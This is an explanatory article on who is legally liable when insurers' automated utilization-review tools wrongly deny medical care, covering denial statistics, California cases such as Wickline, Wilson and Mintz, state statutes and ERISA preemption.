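# Who Is Liable When an Automated System Denies Needed Medical Care

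## How an automated denial is made and who takes part in it

Liability for automated denials of medical care concerns who is legally responsible when software decides, or helps decide, that an insurer won't pay for a patient's treatment, and the decision is wrong and harms the patient. The question arises mostly in the United States, where private insurers and public programs check much of the care they pay for. In this check, called utilization review, the insurer decides whether its plan covers the care and whether the care is medically necessary, a standard that the insurance contract or the law sets. Prior authorization is utilization review done before the patient gets the care.

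An automated gatekeeper is a program that decides, or strongly influences, whether a patient gets care or payment for it. When one contributes to a wrongful denial, meaning a refusal of care or payment the patient was entitled to under the plan or the law, several parties can each blame another. The software firm can say that a doctor made the decision, the doctor who signed the denial can blame the software, and the insurer can say that it refused only payment, not treatment. The patient's own doctor may not have challenged the refusal. No single legal doctrine covers all of these parties. Courts have applied negligence, insurance law and products liability (the law of defective goods), but federal statutes bar some of the suits these would otherwise allow.

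### One request, from the doctor to the appeal

In this invented case, a 78-year-old woman is in hospital after a hip fracture. Her doctor asks her insurer to cover 30 days of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. The government pays the plan a fixed sum for her, however much care she uses. The insurer approves the admission and enters her details into a tool that predicts how long patients like her need to stay. The tool predicts 16 days. On day 17 the insurer ends coverage and she goes home, where she falls on day 20.

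The process starts when the patient's treating doctor sends the insurer a request with a diagnosis and some part of her medical record. The insurer is the deployer, the party that uses the software on patients' claims. The developer, which built the software, may be an outside vendor or a sister company of the insurer. The software's output usually goes to a reviewer, a doctor or nurse who works for the deployer and signs or checks the denial. Medicare Advantage insurers must also have a medical director, who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of every decision about medical necessity, as the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) explains in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

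In 2025 the median answer to a standard request took about a day, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organization, collected the figures from the largest insurers and attributes the speed partly to AI and electronic processing. An insurer that refuses a request writes to the patient and the doctor. The patient can then go without the care, pay for it herself, or appeal, according to HHS OIG. An appeal goes first to the insurer that refused the request. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Patients in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and in plans from the federal insurance marketplace get no automatic independent review.

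A contractor that reviews requests for care can belong to an insurer. UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, owns naviHealth, which handled half of the requests for skilled nursing admission examined in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The contractor denied 14 percent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors.

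Public agencies can also deploy these systems. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had required prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 it began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in six states, covering services that officials consider vulnerable to fraud or abuse. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir 2026), doctors and patients described the trial so far as "horrendous" and full of red tape, while federal officials defended prior authorization as a way to contain costs and reduce fraud.

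### Review before, during and after care

Older insurance plans reviewed claims after treatment, which is called retrospective review. *Legal Implications of Utilization Review*, written by the lawyer William Helvestine when the practice was changing, compares this with two newer forms. In prospective review, the doctor must get approval before treating the patient. In concurrent review, the insurer monitors ongoing treatment, most often a hospital stay, and sets the last day it will pay for. The woman with the hip fracture went through both, because the insurer approved her admission in advance and then cut her stay short.

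When a denial comes after treatment, the patient has already had the care and the dispute is over a bill. When it comes before or during treatment, she is still deciding what to do, and many people cannot pay for the care themselves. Medicare's average payment for a stay in a skilled nursing facility was $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The patient also has to weigh two medical opinions, one from a doctor who has examined her and one from a reviewer who controls payment. Helvestine grants that a reviewer can call the decision a matter of payment only, but thinks it plainly foreseeable that a patient refused payment may go without the treatment.

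Winning an appeal does not undo the delay in care. KFF reports that insurers' refusals of care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five to six days on average. The woman in the example fell three days after her coverage ended.

### Three kinds of automation

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A person writes down in advance which procedures go with which diagnoses, or which test must come before which scan, and the software rejects or sets aside any request that does not match. The best-known example is Cigna's PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. A mistake in a rule affects every claim the rule covers, though it is easy to find once someone looks. HHS OIG found that insurers had refused some payments because their systems were not programmed or updated correctly, and had refused some advanced imaging because the patient had not had an x-ray first,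 which Medicare's own rules do not require.

Other tools rely on statistical prediction. A developer fits a model to the records of many past patients, and the model estimates how many days of care a new patient will need or how likely her request is to meet the standard. The best-known tool of this kind is UnitedHealth's nH Predict. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that nH Predict weighs a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities, and that the company describes it as a guide to care planning, not the maker of coverage decisions. A prediction of 16 days is based on people who resemble the patient on the factors in the model, some of whom may have needed 10 days and others 30. If the model was trained on how long past patients stayed, its predictions may also reflect how long insurers were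 willing to pay. A prediction can therefore be accurate on average and still be a bad reason to send a particular patient home.

The newest tools are language models and similar programs that read text. They extract facts from scanned records, summarize doctors' notes, and can draft the reasons for a decision. A reviewer who reads only the summary sees only part of the record. If the program omits a line about a patient's dizziness when standing, that reviewer will not know about it. One system can combine two or all three kinds of tool. For example, a language model can extract facts from a faxed record and pass them to a fixed rule.

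The best count of insurers' use of AI comes from the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators. Around the end of 2024, 93 insurers answered questions from 16 states, and 84 percent of them were using AI somewhere in their business. Among the 76 that sold individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine were using, planning or exploring AI to deny them, and four of those had it in production. Several insurers added that a human makes every denial.

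Those answers probably understate software's role in denials. NAIC's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow preset rules, so code-matching systems may be missing from the count. The survey also did not cover Medicare Advantage plans. A tool that can only approve requests still determines which ones a person reviews. One insurer described a vendor's program that estimates the probability of medical necessity from clinicians' past decisions and approves requests above a set threshold. The rest go to a person, who may well doubt them because the program did not approve them. For liability, the approve-only design is a safeguard (a feature or procedure that prevents, catches or repairs wrongful denials), but how much it protects patients depends on what that person does.

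### How many denials, and how many of them are wrong

Medicare Advantage has the fullest public figures on prior authorization denials. Its insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7 percent), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In 2023 they denied about 3.2 million of nearly 50 million. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the 2024 denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those.

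For 2025, KFF has gathered figures only from the largest insurers. On average, they refused 12 percent of standard requests and 10 percent of urgent ones, and they reversed 67 percent of the standard refusals that patients or doctors appealed. KFF weighted these averages by enrollment, which it had not done for earlier years, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared to show a trend.

Care after a hospital stay looks different from the rest in the inspector general's reviews. The table's last column is the product of the two columns before it.

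| Request in Medicare Advantage | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The 80.7 percent reversal rate covers only the 11.5 percent of 2024 denials that someone appealed, so it can't be read as the error rate for all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other 88.5 percent were wrong. If every reversal corrected a wrongful denial and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the overall error rate was between 9 percent, if all the unappealed denials were right, and 98 percent, if all of them were wrong. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would put the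 true rate closer to the lower end, but some of them are too ill or too tired to do it.

A reversal does not always correct an error, since the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF also notes that an insurer's quality rating suffers if the independent reviewer sides with the patient, so an insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to concede them.

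A better method is to draw denials at random and have doctors read the files. HHS OIG did this with 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13 percent of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is the most useful single number available, but it predates many of the current tools. It also predates a federal rule that since 2024 has held these insurers to traditional Medicare's criteria, which ought to have removed one of the main causes of error. For skilled nursing the rate may well be higher, since appeals alone reversed 17 percent of denials there. HHS OIG is reviewing medical records for this kind of care, but its *Medicare Advantage Organizations' Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024) gives fiscal year 2028 as the expected end of the series.

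None of these figures separates denials influenced by software from denials a person made alone, so an injured patient cannot prove much with them and has to show what went wrong in her own case.

### The elements of negligence

The usual legal route is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonable person or firm would have done in that position, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage the law compensates. If the fall broke a bone, the woman with the hip fracture can easily prove damage. The breach might be that the insurer ended her coverage based on a prediction, without checking whether she could walk safely yet. Helvestine considers causation typically the biggest obstacle in suits over utilization review.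 It is unresolved here because the invented facts do not include whether her doctor objected to the discharge or whether she would have fallen in the facility too.

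## When careless review of a claim is negligence

To sue her insurer for negligence, the hip-fracture patient must first show that it owed her a duty, meaning a legal obligation to look after her safety as well as pay what the plan promised. The cases recognizing such a duty come mainly from the California Court of Appeal, which ranks below the state's supreme court. They carry authority in California, but judges elsewhere can treat them only as persuasive. Even in California, many patients cannot use them because federal law, especially ERISA (the statute that governs most employer health plans), displaces their claims.

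### Careless review, malpractice and breach of the policy

The duty of care in utilization review requires an insurer to use reasonable care in deciding whether a plan will cover treatment, so that the decision does not physically injure the patient. It concerns how the insurer reaches its decision, such as which records its staff read and whether anyone spoke to the treating doctor.

Malpractice is a doctor's or hospital's failure to treat a patient with the ordinary skill of the profession. A health plan in California cannot commit malpractice because state law does not class plans as health care providers, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Watanabe v. CA Physicians' Service* (2008).

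An insurer breaches the policy by refusing a treatment the plan covers, however closely it studied the file, so a careless review is not a breach if the plan excludes the treatment. Contract damages can also be tiny. Maria Watanabe sued Blue Shield of California after her medical group refused her a brain scan and doctors in Japan later found a cyst in her brain. The jury awarded her $65 for breach of contract, the price of a visit to an optometrist.

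One denial can involve all of these. If the insurer stopped the hip-fracture patient's coverage without checking whether she could walk, it was careless. If Medicare's rules entitled her to more days, the insurer also broke the terms of her plan. A doctor who sent her home despite believing it was unsafe may have committed malpractice.

### Eight days asked, four granted

*Wickline v. State of California*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 1986, was the first attempt to hold a payer responsible for a patient's injury in this way, as far as the judges knew. Lois Wickline had a blockage in her aorta, the body's main artery. She was covered by Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, which approved surgery and ten days in hospital. In January 1977 a vascular surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, replaced part of the artery with a synthetic graft. He reopened the wound the same day to remove a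 clot, and operated again five days later to relieve spasms in the blood vessels of her leg. As her discharge date approached, he decided that she needed eight more days in hospital, mainly so that he could watch the leg and act at once in an emergency.

A hospital nurse put the request on a form, which every doctor who later testified considered complete and accurate. It went to a Medi-Cal nurse, who could approve the full eight days on her own but could not refuse them or grant fewer. (Approve-only software has the same limit.) She thought eight days was too many, so she telephoned William Glassman, a Medi-Cal doctor who was free. Glassman, a general surgeon, granted four days over the phone and saw the form only afterwards, when it reached him for signature.

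The Medi-Cal reviewer could not later remember why he had chosen four days. When he read the form for his testimony, he noted that Wickline could walk with help. He also noted that the form gave no information about her temperature, diet or bowel function, so he had presumed they were satisfactory. Her lawyers replied that these signs had almost nothing to do with the circulation in her leg. Medi-Cal employed vascular specialists he could have consulted, and the judges inferred that he had not.

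Wickline went home on January 21, over her own protest. Her three treating doctors knew they could telephone Medi-Cal and ask for more time, but none of them did. Polonsky testified that he thought Medi-Cal's consultants cared more for the state's interest than the patient's, and that Medi-Cal had the power to tell him when to discharge her. Within days the leg was painful and losing its color. She returned to the hospital on January 30 with a clot and an infection that made the clot too dangerous to remove. Polonsky amputated the leg below the knee, and surgeons later amputated it above the knee. Polonsky believed he would have saved the leg if she had stayed the full eight days. Another of her doctors, Leonard Kovner, testified that the discharge had not contributed to the loss.

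The jury found for Wickline, but the appeal court reversed the verdict. Experts on both sides had agreed that the treating doctor decides when a patient leaves hospital, and every medical witness had agreed that the discharge met the standards of the time. The court concluded that Medi-Cal had not overridden the doctors' judgment on January 21, because nobody had asked it for more days by then.

Two general statements in the opinion have mattered more than the result. The first is that payers can be liable when medically inappropriate decisions result from "defects in the design or implementation of cost ...", for example when a payer arbitrarily ignores or unreasonably overrides appeals made for the patient. The second is that a doctor who "complies without protest" with a payer's limit, against his medical judgment, keeps ultimate responsibility for the patient and cannot use the payer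 as a "liability scapegoat".

The first statement helps patients less than it appears to. Medi-Cal's chief consultant in Los Angeles had testified that his doctors relied only on the form, did not call treating doctors because of their workload, and treated any fact missing from the form as insignificant. This cost control left out most of what the treating doctors knew, but the court never considered whether it was defective, because it had already decided that the discharge was the doctors' own decision.

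### The reviewer's refusal as a cause of death

Four years later, in *Wilson v. Blue Cross of So. California* (1990), the same division of the California Court of Appeal heard a case in which the treating doctor had not agreed that the patient was ready to leave. Howard Wilson Jr. entered a Los Angeles hospital on March 1, 1983, with major depression, drug dependency and anorexia. His doctor planned three to four weeks of treatment. On March 11 Western Medical, a firm that reviewed hospital stays for Blue Cross, refused to approve a longer stay. The family could not pay, the hospital discharged him, and he killed himself on March 31.

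The trial judge had relied on *Wickline* to dismiss the family's suit. The appeal court reversed the dismissal and narrowed *Wickline*, its own earlier opinion. It said the passage on the doctor's ultimate responsibility was dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts, and did not correctly state the law of causation in all contexts. (The passage on defective cost controls was also unnecessary to a decision in the state's favor, though the *Wilson* court quoted with approval the sentence before it, on payers' responsibility for care that patients did not get.) Under the court's test, the question was whether the reviewer's refusal was a substantial factor in causing the death. Several parties can each be a substantial factor, so a doctor's part in a discharge does not by itself clear the insurer.

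The evidence was enough to put that question to a jury. Wilson's doctor believed that Wilson still needed hospital care and would probably have lived with the planned treatment. On the evidence before the court, money was the only reason for the discharge. The policy let the patient's own doctor decide whether hospital care was needed, and it covered up to 30 days a year for mental illness. Western Medical had reviewed the stay without knowing whether the policy allowed such a review, and had applied federal Medicare standards to a privately insured man. An insurer would make the same mistake if it used software written for one plan's rules to review another plan's claims.

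Western Medical also argued that the doctor had not used its informal procedure for reconsideration. The judges answered that no defendant had proved such a request would have succeeded, and that the availability of an appeal did not show, as a matter of law, that the refusal was unrelated to the death. They also rejected the argument that the public interest in controlling costs gave reviewers immunity. They reinstated the claim against the firm's own doctor, John Wasserman, on a procedural ground, but noted that the same reasoning applied to him. A reviewer who signs a denial can therefore be sued personally. The judges sent the case back without finding that anyone had been careless.

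### A duty to plan members

The California Court of Appeal stated the duty most clearly in *Mintz v. Blue Cross* (2009). David Mintz, who had cancer that had spread in his lungs, belonged to a health plan that California's public pension agency funded and Blue Cross administered. In October 2006 Blue Cross refused to cover radio frequency ablation, a procedure that destroys tumors with heat, because it considered the procedure investigational. Its written policy classified the procedure as medically necessary for liver tumors but investigational for lung tumors. Mintz's doctor's office had at first reported an approval, but only because it had mistakenly entered the code for the liver. According to Mintz, nobody at Blue Cross contacted his doctors before refusing, and the refusal letter didn't mention his right to an independent outside review.

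Mintz sued the administrator, Blue Cross, on several grounds. The court held that an administrator owes plan members due care to protect them from physical injury caused by its benefit decisions. It reasoned that utilization review is meant to affect members, that harm from a careless refusal is foreseeable, and that liability would discourage carelessness. But Blue Cross could not be liable for interfering with the insurance contract, because it was the agent of a party to that contract, and a denial of benefits alone was not outrageous enough to count as deliberate or reckless infliction of emotional distress.

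Blue Cross objected that earlier cases had excused insurance adjusters and auditors from any duty to people outside their contracts. The court replied that those cases involved only lost money, and that the balance is different when someone may be injured or die. Blue Cross also suggested that fear of lawsuits would lead it to grant claims it would otherwise refuse. The court doubted this, particularly if Blue Cross was earning incentives for keeping costs down, as Mintz alleged.

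*Mintz* covers both the decision to refuse care and the related paperwork. If an insurer's letter-writing program omitted the patient's right to outside review, the patient could make the same complaint as Mintz. However, the court ruled only on whether his complaint stated a valid claim, and noted that he had not said what physical harm the refusal caused him.

### When the insurer hands review to someone else

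Insurers often pay a medical group a fixed sum per patient and let the group decide which treatments are necessary. Section 1371.25 of California's Health and Safety Code makes plans, the entities they contract with, and providers each responsible for their own acts and omissions and not for one another's. In *Watanabe* the court read this as ruling out vicarious liability, which is liability for somebody else's fault. The medical group had refused the brain scan and Watanabe had not appealed to Blue Shield, so Blue Shield had done nothing it could be held liable for. The group had settled with her for $150,000, which more than offset the $65.

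The California Court of Appeal applied the same rule in *Martin v. PacifiCare of Cal.* (2011), where the carelessness was much plainer. Elsie Martin had a Medicare Advantage plan from PacifiCare, which had delegated her care and its review to Bright Medical Group. In 2003 doctors found a large aneurysm, a weakened and bulging blood vessel, in her brain. In September a neurosurgeon at the University of Southern California asked Bright to approve a diagnostic scan there and, if the scan showed it was possible, immediate treatment with platinum coils.

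A family practitioner who chaired Bright's review committee refused the request without speaking to the neurosurgeon or the patient's primary care doctor. He approved only a scan at Bright's own hospital, and conceded at trial that the reasons in the refusal letter were false. Bright's staff did not show the neurosurgeon's urgent fax of November 12 to any doctor at the time, so it went unanswered. Bright approved the treatment on December 18, and the university scheduled it as routine for February 4. The aneurysm burst on January 10, and the patient died six days later.

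Bright settled with the family, but the claim against PacifiCare failed. The family argued that an insurer cannot collect premiums and then delegate its obligations, and that only PacifiCare, as the party to Martin's contract, could be liable for bad faith (an insurer's unreasonable refusal to honor its policy). The judges answered that whether liability is vicarious depends on whose conduct caused the harm, and that the evidence showed only Bright's conduct. They added that if Martin or someone acting for her had taken the dispute to PacifiCare, its own response would have been open to challenge.

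*Martin* bears directly on software because the family also pleaded that PacifiCare was liable for how it designed and implemented the review standards it gave Bright. The bar would not have covered that claim, since it concerned PacifiCare's own act, but the family offered too little evidence for it at trial and did not pursue it on appeal. They also argued that PacifiCare should have noticed Bright's failures, but they did not show that it had neglected to monitor Bright or that monitoring would have revealed them.

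The statute's wording covers any entity that contracts with a plan, so an insurer that hires an outside firm to run a prediction tool may well try the same defense. It should fail where the insurer chose the tool, set the rule for using it and ended the coverage itself, since those are its own acts. The California Supreme Court went a little further on delegation in an opinion posted on the California Courts website. It recognized a duty on plans that delegate payment to a medical group they should know cannot pay, but the duty protects emergency care providers, not patients.

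### Statutes that impose ordinary care

Texas and California impose a duty of care on health plans by statute. Texas did so in 1997, in chapter 88 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code. California's statute, section 3428 of its Civil Code, applies to services provided since January 2001. FindLaw's copy of section 3428 is current to January 2026.

| | Texas, chapter 88 | California, section 3428 |
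|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | A careless decision that affects the quality of care and harms the patient | A careless denial, delay or change of recommended, covered care that does substantial harm |
| Liability for others | Employees, agents, and representatives the plan controls or influences | Not addressed; section 1371.25 bars vicarious liability |
| Recovery from doctors | Void if it rests on a contract clause covering the plan's own conduct | Barred, whether by contract or by general principles of fairness |
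| Steps before suing | Use up the plan's appeals, or give notice and accept independent review | Finish independent review, unless substantial harm has happened or is imminent |
| Exempt | Employers; since 2005, all ERISA plans | Employers |

Substantial harm in California includes death, serious impairment of a limb or bodily function, severe chronic pain and significant financial loss. A broken bone from a fall would probably qualify if it left the patient unable to walk as before. Texas does not require substantial harm. It holds an insurer to the care an ordinarily prudent insurer would use, and a doctor working for an insurer to the care an ordinarily prudent doctor in the same specialty would use. An insurer could defend a software cut-off under the insurer standard by showing that its competitors use similar ones, although common practice is not always prudent. The doctor standard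 is harder to meet for a reviewer who signs a denial without reading the file.

Texas law also weakens an insurer's argument that it only refused to pay. A plan can defend itself by showing both that it took no part in the treatment decision and that it did not deny or delay payment for treatment a provider had recommended. An insurer that cut off coverage against the doctor's advice cannot use this defense.

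Neither statute lets a plan pass its own liability to the treating doctor. Section 3428 also creates no new liability for harm that a treating doctor's negligence caused, and section 1371.25 does not stop courts from dividing responsibility by fault. An insurer can therefore tell a jury that the doctor is mostly to blame, though the doctor pays only if the patient also sued the doctor or the insurer brings the doctor into the case another way. In *Martin*, PacifiCare filed an indemnity claim against Bright, but the trial court dismissed it after Bright settled with the family in good faith.

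The bans do not refer to software firms. California's protects providers, and the Texas ban lists doctors, hospitals, other providers and pharmaceutical companies. These statutes therefore do not stop an insurer from making its developer pay the cost of a wrongful denial, or from agreeing to pay the developer's.

Section 3428 does not define medically necessary care. According to CalMatters, a 2025 bill would have defined it as legally prescribed care that is reasonable and meets the medical community's standard. That would have given patients a definition independent of the insurer's criteria or software. The bill died in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB980*.

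### What the reviewer's license exposes

Doctors who review claims for insurers often argue that they are not practicing medicine. John Murphy, medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, made that argument after he refused in December 1992 to authorize a patient's gallbladder surgery, which he judged not medically necessary. Her surgeon operated anyway, a later laboratory examination supported the need for surgery, and Blue Cross paid. The surgeon then complained to the state medical board, which voted to send Murphy a letter of concern about "an inappropriate medical decision which could have caused harm to a patient".

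Murphy and Blue Cross sued to stop the board, but the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled against them in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997). The judges reasoned that Murphy made a medical decision when he substituted his judgment for that of two doctors on whether a patient needed an operation, even though he never treated her. The state's insurance regulator had found no violation, and it could act only on an insurer's repeated practices, so a patient with a single complaint had little hope of help from it. In *State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts v. Richard Fallon, M.D* (2001), the Missouri Supreme Court followed the Arizona ruling and held that ERISA does not prevent a medical board from investigating a reviewer, even where ERISA bars the patient's own malpractice claim.

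Murphy received only a letter of concern, which in Arizona is a public advisory notice. It does not discipline the doctor, but the board can use it in later proceedings. A license case also pays the patient nothing, but it is brought against the reviewer personally, and a board can in principle suspend or revoke the license the job depends on.

Software complicates that exposure because a reviewer who accepts whatever a program recommends could claim to have made no medical judgment. The Missouri judges stressed that Richard Fallon had applied medical training to a particular patient rather than simply looking up a list of covered procedures. Still, the claim should be a poor defense for someone whose signature certifies that care is not medically necessary, since making that judgment was the reviewer's job. The reviewer has a better argument if the program supplied only a summary. In Murphy's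 case, the trial judge limited the board to asking whether his decision was reasonable on the record he had been given. A doctor could meet that test by reasoning soundly from a summary that left out the decisive fact, unless the board also asks why the doctor did not request the full record.

Boards also have trouble finding the reviewers. Reporters at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found no comprehensive database of insurers' doctors and had to identify them from regulatory filings, lawsuits and LinkedIn profiles. Many of these doctors work in a different state from the patient. In a report, the Federation of State Medical Boards asks boards to consider requiring such reviewers to be licensed in the patient's state, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. It also calls for state laws requiring a locally licensed doctor in the same or a similar specialty. A 2025 Texas bill, as introduced,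 proposed requiring a Texas-licensed doctor to direct utilization review.

### Is a software cut-off a defect in design?

The hip-fracture patient's insurer stopped paying as soon as her predicted 16 days were up. Because *Wickline* concerned defects in an insurer's procedure, she has to show that the insurer used the prediction carelessly, but she does not have to prove that the software was a defective product.

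Approving a fixed number of days in advance is not a defect in itself. Medi-Cal approved ten days for Lois Wickline's surgery before anyone knew how she would recover, and the dispute was only about what happened when those days ran out. If the hip-fracture patient's insurer had used day 16 as a date to review her case, with a nurse reading the therapist's notes and able to extend the stay, she would have little to complain of. She would have a stronger complaint if coverage ended automatically unless someone intervened, or if the reviewer saw the prediction but none of the notes, because then nothing that happened to her in the facility could affect the decision. An insurer that stops paying for everyone at the predicted date also knows in advance that it will often be wrong. That seems to be what a design defect should mean, because the harm results from the procedure working as planned.

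Her insurer's best answer is *Wickline*, where the state won even though Glassman had decided by telephone, from a form with little information. She can reply that the state won because Wickline's own doctors had decided to discharge her, within accepted standards, so the court did not decide whether Glassman's review was adequate. Polonsky had testified that a doctor in 1977 was not permitted to decide on a patient's care without seeing the patient, reading the chart or talking to the treating doctor. *Mintz* is stronger authority for her on the duty, because it covers benefit decisions directly and does not depend on an exception for defects.

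*Martin* shows how such a claim can still fail. The claimant would need the insurer's instructions to its reviewers and figures on how often they departed from the predicted date. Figures on how many requests for more days succeeded would also help. Without such records, a court may treat the denial as one unlucky decision and find no faulty design.

### How much protest is enough

The treating doctor's conduct affects the doctor's liability and the insurer's in different ways. If the doctor agreed on day 17 that the patient was ready to go home, and other doctors would reasonably have agreed, *Wickline* favors the insurer, which then has a strong argument that it refused nothing the doctor thought she needed.

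A doctor who thought the discharge unsafe but did not object is in Polonsky's position without his defense that the discharge met medical standards. The insurer may still be liable, because under *Wilson* the doctor's silence does not end the patient's suit. To rely on that silence, the insurer would have to show either that an objection would not have changed its own part in the harm or that the doctor's conduct was the real cause.

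No court in these cases listed the steps a doctor must take to protest enough. The *Wickline* court asked for "some effort" to keep the patient in hospital, which would not require the doctor to succeed or to treat her for free (Polonsky had testified that he would have paid the bill himself if her condition had been critical). For the hip-fracture patient, a sensible minimum would be to request more days before coverage ended and to include facts the prediction left out, such as her dizziness on standing and how far she could walk unaided. If the insurer refused, the doctor should ask for an urgent appeal or help her file one, tell her plainly that going home was a risk, and record all of this in her chart. A doctor who considered the discharge dangerous should also not write in the chart that she was fit to leave.

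The protest also has to reach whoever has the final say. Elsie Martin's primary care doctor asked Bright's medical director to reconsider, and her neurosurgeon sent Bright an urgent fax, but neither the doctors nor her family contacted PacifiCare, and the claim against PacifiCare failed. When a contractor runs the review, the doctor should write to both the contractor and the insurer. An answer from the insurer makes the refusal its own act, and an insurer that ignores the letter comes close to the example of a defect given in *Wickline*. Texas law forbids plans to drop doctors for advocating on a patient's behalf.

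Even a prompt protest might have come too late, since she fell three days after coverage stopped. California excuses patients from finishing independent review when substantial harm happens first, so an unfinished appeal would not by itself defeat her claim under section 3428. The appeal would also show that her insurer had a chance to correct its mistake before she fell, a chance Medi-Cal never had with Lois Wickline.

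## Laws that block or narrow a patient's suit

The duty of care in California and Texas comes from state law, which federal law often overrides through what lawyers call preemption. Preemption can remove a patient's claim for damages, depending mainly on where her coverage comes from. How carelessly the insurer handled her request usually makes no difference.

Suppose the 14 extra days that the hip-fracture patient's doctor wanted would have cost $7,000, and her fall caused $200,000 in harm, counting treatment, pain and lost independence. If she had bought her own policy, she could ask a jury for the $200,000. If a private employer had provided her coverage, the most she could recover from the plan would be the $7,000, and only if she had stayed in the facility and paid the bill. Because she went home, she would get nothing. Her actual coverage is Medicare Advantage, which leaves her in nearly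 the same position under a different statute.

### How ERISA takes over a suit

ERISA governs most private employers' health plans, but not government plans or most church plans. Congress passed it in 1974, largely to protect pensions, and wanted plans operating in many states to follow one set of rules.

Section 514 of the statute overrides state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, except laws that regulate insurance. Section 502(a) lists the suits a plan member can bring. She can sue for benefits due under the plan, or to enforce or clarify her rights under it. She can also seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or "other appropriate equitable relief", which mostly excludes damages. The list does not include a suit for an injury caused by a wrongful denial.

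The U.S. Supreme Court treated ERISA's list of remedies as exclusive in *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987), so a state cannot add to it. In a typical case, the patient sues in state court for negligence. The insurer moves the case to federal court and argues that her claim is really one for benefits. If the judge agrees, the judge will dismiss her complaint unless she rewrites it as an ERISA claim.

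Many ERISA plans give their administrator discretion to decide who qualifies for benefits. When a patient sues for benefits under such a plan, the court asks only whether the refusal was reasonable, so the patient can lose even if the judge would have decided differently.

### A reviewer's mistake with no remedy

In *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc.*, Judge King (1992), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana and Texas, applied these rules to utilization review. Florence Corcoran worked for South Central Bell and had a high-risk pregnancy in 1989. Near the end, her obstetrician ordered her into the hospital so that he could monitor the fetus around the clock. He had done the same in an earlier pregnancy and had to operate when the fetus went into distress. United HealthCare, which reviewed hospital stays for Bell's plan, decided that she did not need to be in the hospital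 and approved ten hours a day of home nursing instead. She entered the hospital on October 3 and went home on October 12. On October 25, while no nurse was on duty, the fetus went into distress and died.

Bell's medical consultant had privately asked another obstetrician about Mrs. Corcoran while handling a separate request for disability pay. That obstetrician warned that the company would take a considerable risk by rejecting her own doctor's advice. The Corcorans alleged that the plan's administrator never gave United her full medical background.

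United argued that it had only decided what the plan would pay for, while the Corcorans argued that it had made a wrong medical decision. The court agreed that United made medical decisions. United's own booklet told members that its staff assessed the need for hospitalization, and the judges recognized that refusing coverage in advance steers patients toward the treatment the insurer will pay for. Insurers expect advance review to save money in this way. But the court held that United made these decisions in order to decide on benefits, so the suit concerned the handling of a benefit claim and ERISA preempted it. The judges feared that allowing such suits would subject reviewers to a different standard in each state, and that plans would cover less care to offset the added cost.

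Judge King found it troubling that the couple had "no remedy, state or federal, for what may have been a serious mistake". She added that without liability, bad medical judgments would cost the plans nothing, so plans would have one less reason to hire careful reviewers. She suggested that Congress reconsider ERISA, which it passed before this kind of advance review existed.

### Poor care and refused care

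Three years later, in *Dukes v. U.S. Healthcare* (1995), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states allowed some patients' suits to proceed. Darryl Dukes's doctor had ordered blood tests that a hospital refused to perform. Dukes died soon afterwards with very high blood sugar, which an earlier test might have revealed. His widow sued his health maintenance organization (HMO), a plan that provides care through its own network, for its providers' malpractice and for choosing them carelessly.

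She did not claim that the plan had refused to cover anything. The court reasoned that ERISA lets members sue for benefits they did not get, but her complaint concerned the quality of the care he did get, so her case could return to state court. The judges distinguished *Corcoran* because United had only reviewed care, while U.S. Healthcare had arranged it.

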